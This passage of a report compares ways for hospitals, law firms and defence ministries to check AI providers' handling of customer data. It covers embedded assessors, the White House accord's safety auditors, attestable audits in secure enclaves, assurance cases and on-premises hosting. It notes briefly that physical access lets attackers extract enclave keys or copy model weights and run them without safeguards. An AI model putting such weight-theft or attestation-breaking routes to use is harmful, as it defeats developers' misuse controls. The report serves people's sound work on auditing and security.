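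OpenAI also keeps considerable control. It can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This would matter a great deal in a study of retention, because engineers often mention a leaking log to each other long before anyone formally reports it. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that assessors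 can ask to speak to other employees.

Another group of auditors is due by 31 December 2026 under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that six AI companies signed in September. The accord commits each company to controls on its models' capabilities and alignment "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The controls must also stop models from breaking into other systems. An external auditor assesses whether the controls work. The White House described the auditor's job as "to monitor model safety", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

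Neither description mentions customer data. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord sets no detailed standard for what auditors must test, so a company could add customer data to the audit. Amazon and Microsoft, which host many of these models for customers, did not sign the accord, so a hospital that uses Claude through Bedrock would still need separate evidence about AWS.

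Who pays the auditor also matters. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for an embedded evaluation led by Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

### Audits that nobody has to read

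Auditors often need to examine things that a company cannot safely show them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the model and the auditor's tests together inside a TEE, so that neither side sees the other's secrets.

The TEE first generates an encryption key and proves through attestation what software it is running. The developer encrypts the model's weights so that only the TEE can read them, and the auditor does the same with the test program and its questions. The TEE runs the tests and releases a single overall result. The hardware signs a statement that ties this result to hashes of the model, the program and the questions, and the TEE publishes the statement in a transparency log. When a customer later sends a prompt, another TEE checks that it has loaded the model the auditor tested and returns a signed statement with the answer.

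Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran a compressed version of the small model Llama-3.1 8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. At the paper's prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, about 48 times as much. Most of the difference was because Nitro Enclaves could not use a GPU. They think a version with confidential GPUs might cost only about five times as much as ordinary inference.

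The prototype's tests measured general knowledge, summarising and toxic answers, so the signed results don't show whether a provider keeps prompts. The design gives each user session a fresh virtual machine with blank memory and no permanent storage, but this protects only customers of a service built this way.

The same method could be adapted to check retention and training. The provider would load a log store or a training dataset into the TEE, the hospital would load its canaries, and an agreed program would release only the number of matches. The hospital would not see other customers' text, and the provider would not learn which strings to filter out. However, the provider chooses what to load, so a count of zero means little if the copies are in a store it left out. The method would therefore work best alongside an AAL-3 auditor who could examine any system.

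Schnabl and colleagues also suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that people can choose which attestation to trust. This makes the results harder to forge, but it also makes secrets easier to steal because they are loaded onto more machines. If each of three technologies has an independent 5% chance of being broken, an attacker has about a 0.01% chance of being able to forge all three results, but a 14% chance of being able to read the loaded data on at least one machine. For a search through patients' notes, a single well-guarded machine may be better.

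Companies have started to try similar audits. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tested software from the non-profit OpenMined for evaluations inside secure enclaves on NVIDIA H100 GPUs, though only with small systems that were not in production.

### An assurance case for a hospital group

A customer has to combine this evidence into a decision. Engineers in safety-critical industries do this with an assurance case, which sets out a claim, the argument for it, the evidence for each step and the remaining doubt. Writing the steps down makes it easier to notice evidence that is irrelevant to the claim.

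Suppose a group of 20 hospitals wants to summarise discharge notes with one of OpenAI's frontier models. It uses the API under ZDR with Private Safety Processing, has signed a health data agreement, and calls only endpoints that ZDR covers. The group's overall claim is that for the next year OpenAI will not train on the notes, will keep no copy beyond the listed exceptions, will not let its staff read them, and will warn the group before any of this changes.

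| Claim | Evidence available today | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| No training | The contract; ZDR accounts cannot opt in to sharing; OpenAI's SOC 2 report covers confidentiality and privacy | No assessor's published scope includes a search of the training data for customers' text |
| No retention beyond the exceptions | ZDR terms and account settings; the SOC 2 report; by OpenAI's account, the 2025 court order found nothing to preserve at ZDR endpoints | Crash dumps, subcontractors' systems and other copies that nobody listed |
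| No staff access | Misuse alerts contain no prompts or answers; without stored text, staff have little to open | Engineers who can reach a running server; reviewers of flagged images |
| Notice of change | OpenAI must notify a customer in writing before it makes a model ineligible for ZDR | No stated notice period; other terms can change during the contract |

A note can enter a training set only if a copy survives the request and the provider's software then selects that copy. ZDR is meant to keep copies from surviving, and a filter that separates business customers' data from consumers' chats should keep any surviving copy from being selected. Providers need this filter because consumer chats can be legitimate training data. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists Anthropic's own products among its data sources. An assessor could test the filter by sending canaries through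 a business account without ZDR, where the filter is the main barrier, and then searching the training data for them.

Zero retention does not stop an engineer from reading a prompt in a running server's memory, which weakens the argument about staff. The group would therefore need evidence about who can log in to the servers, at least until OpenAI offers Private Inference more widely.

The group can use its doubts about each claim to estimate its confidence in the overall claim. Suppose it sees a 3% chance that the claim about training is false, 10% for retention, 5% for staff access and 30% for notice. The chance that at least one is false is then between 30%, the largest of these, and 48%, their sum. The group can therefore be between 52% and 70% confident in the overall claim. The exact figure depends on how likely the claims are to be false together. For example, a hidden log would make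 the retention claim false and also give staff something to read.

These figures are invented, but they suggest what to fix first. An expensive audit that halved the doubt about retention would raise the lower limit from 52% to 57%. A contract clause requiring 90 days' notice of any change would raise it to 77%, by cutting the doubt about changes from 30% to 5%. AWS introduced a data-sharing setting with Claude Fable 5 without announcing it, which justifies some pessimism about whether users will get notice.

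The assurance case also needs to state what would make it expire. Brundage and colleagues describe a common audit failure called "configuration drift", in which the audited system changes but people keep relying on the old findings. They want conclusions to lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. The hospital group's case should lapse if the group moves to a new model, region or endpoint, or if OpenAI changes its retention terms or adds a subcontractor that can read prompts. The group's software could check the account's settings every hour and stop sending notes if they change.

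The case would have to change if the group's doctors used a different product, such as ChatGPT for Healthcare. OpenAI says that customers of that product control how long it keeps their data, and does not list the API under that commitment. The second claim would then have to be that OpenAI deletes chats after the period the group has chosen. That is a weaker claim, because a thief or a court could obtain the chats before OpenAI deletes them.

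### A law firm and a defence ministry

A law firm with the same contract might worry most that an opponent will obtain its clients' files through a court. The exception for retention required by law matters little to the hospitals, but it leaves the firm exposed to this risk, and evidence that the provider is honest does not reduce the risk much.

The firm should therefore give most weight to evidence that the provider has nothing to hand over. If monitoring logs are kept in the firm's own cloud account, as both OpenAI and Anthropic now allow, an opponent who wants them would normally have to ask the firm, which can then argue that they are privileged. The firm should also require the provider to report any legal demand for the firm's data, where the law permits, so that the firm can object in time.

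The rule that keeps customer data away from METR benefits the firm, because an auditor that copied the firm's files would be one more organisation that a court could order to produce them. The remaining risk is that a judge orders the provider to start storing future requests. A public log of the service's software would at least reveal that change.

A defence ministry may have to assume that the host is lying, perhaps because a foreign government can compel or infiltrate it. The ministry then can't use as evidence anything the host produces or controls, including the contract, the settings page, the access logs and most of what an auditor sees on a visit. Attestation from the host's machines also loses much of its value, because someone with physical access can extract the signing keys.

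In principle, an AAL-4 audit is meant for this situation. Brundage and colleagues modelled that level partly on how arms control treaties are verified. It includes taking some hardware apart to look for tampering and rewarding employees who report undisclosed computing. In January 2026 they judged such an audit infeasible. Until that changes, the ministry's best evidence is what it can check for itself, such as who enters the building and which cables leave it.

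### Three ways to rely less on the host

Customers can also rely on fewer promises by changing where the model runs. Attested hosting leaves the model on the provider's or a cloud company's machines but proves what software those machines are running. An isolated cloud cuts the service off from the public internet and restricts who can work on it, as at the Defense Department's highest impact level. The third option is to run the model's weights on the customer's own premises.

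| | Attested hosting | Isolated cloud | Customer's premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the customer still trusts | Chip makers, whoever reviewed the software, and the host not to tamper with the hardware | The cloud company and its cleared staff | Its own administrators and suppliers |
| Capability | Mainly open models and Apple's or Google's own features | Leading closed models, if the developer agrees, though new versions probably arrive later | Open models, or a closed one by special agreement |
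| Monitoring for misuse | Has to run inside the protected environment | Cleared staff or the customer | The customer alone |
| Security of the weights | Encrypted in memory on the host's machines | Another guarded site to defend | The customer could copy them |

Attested hosting of an open model would remove most of the hospital group's doubt about forgotten logs, if someone had read the software. The group would give up some capability. It can measure how much this matters by having doctors compare each model's summaries of a few hundred old notes without knowing which model wrote them. The group may not need the strongest model for plain-language summaries, but it might for a difficult diagnosis.

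An isolated cloud can offer stronger models, such as the GPT-4 that Microsoft ran for American intelligence agencies, but a company still operates the cloud. A ministry that distrusts that company gains little from the isolation. It gains more if its own staff hold the cloud's administrator accounts and control every transfer into or out of it.

Running the model on the ministry's premises solves that problem but puts the developer's weights at risk of theft. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Anyone who stole it could run it without the developer's safeguards against its use for hacking or weapons research. The developer could insist on encrypting the weights inside a TEE, but the ministry would have physical access to the machine, so a dishonest customer could copy the weights using the same cheap attacks that let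 a dishonest host read prompts.

Some developers may accept this risk for a few governments. Brundage and colleagues note that an audit of a developer's main product could overlook other systems, such as custom weights transferred to a customer's datacentre. The developer would also lose the ability to monitor for misuse. A ministry that wanted one of Anthropic's Covered Models on its own premises would need an exception to the 30-day retention rule, or would have to store the records and run the monitoring software itself.

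With open weights, the developer has no secret to protect, and the ministry does not have to negotiate with it over monitoring. The ministry has to monitor use itself, including for misuse by its own employees. It also has to check the model and the surrounding software for hidden faults before installing them, and keep the machines patched without connecting them to the internet. A badly run server at the ministry could leak more than a well-run cloud, so this option suits organisations that already operate classified networks better than it suits a hospital.
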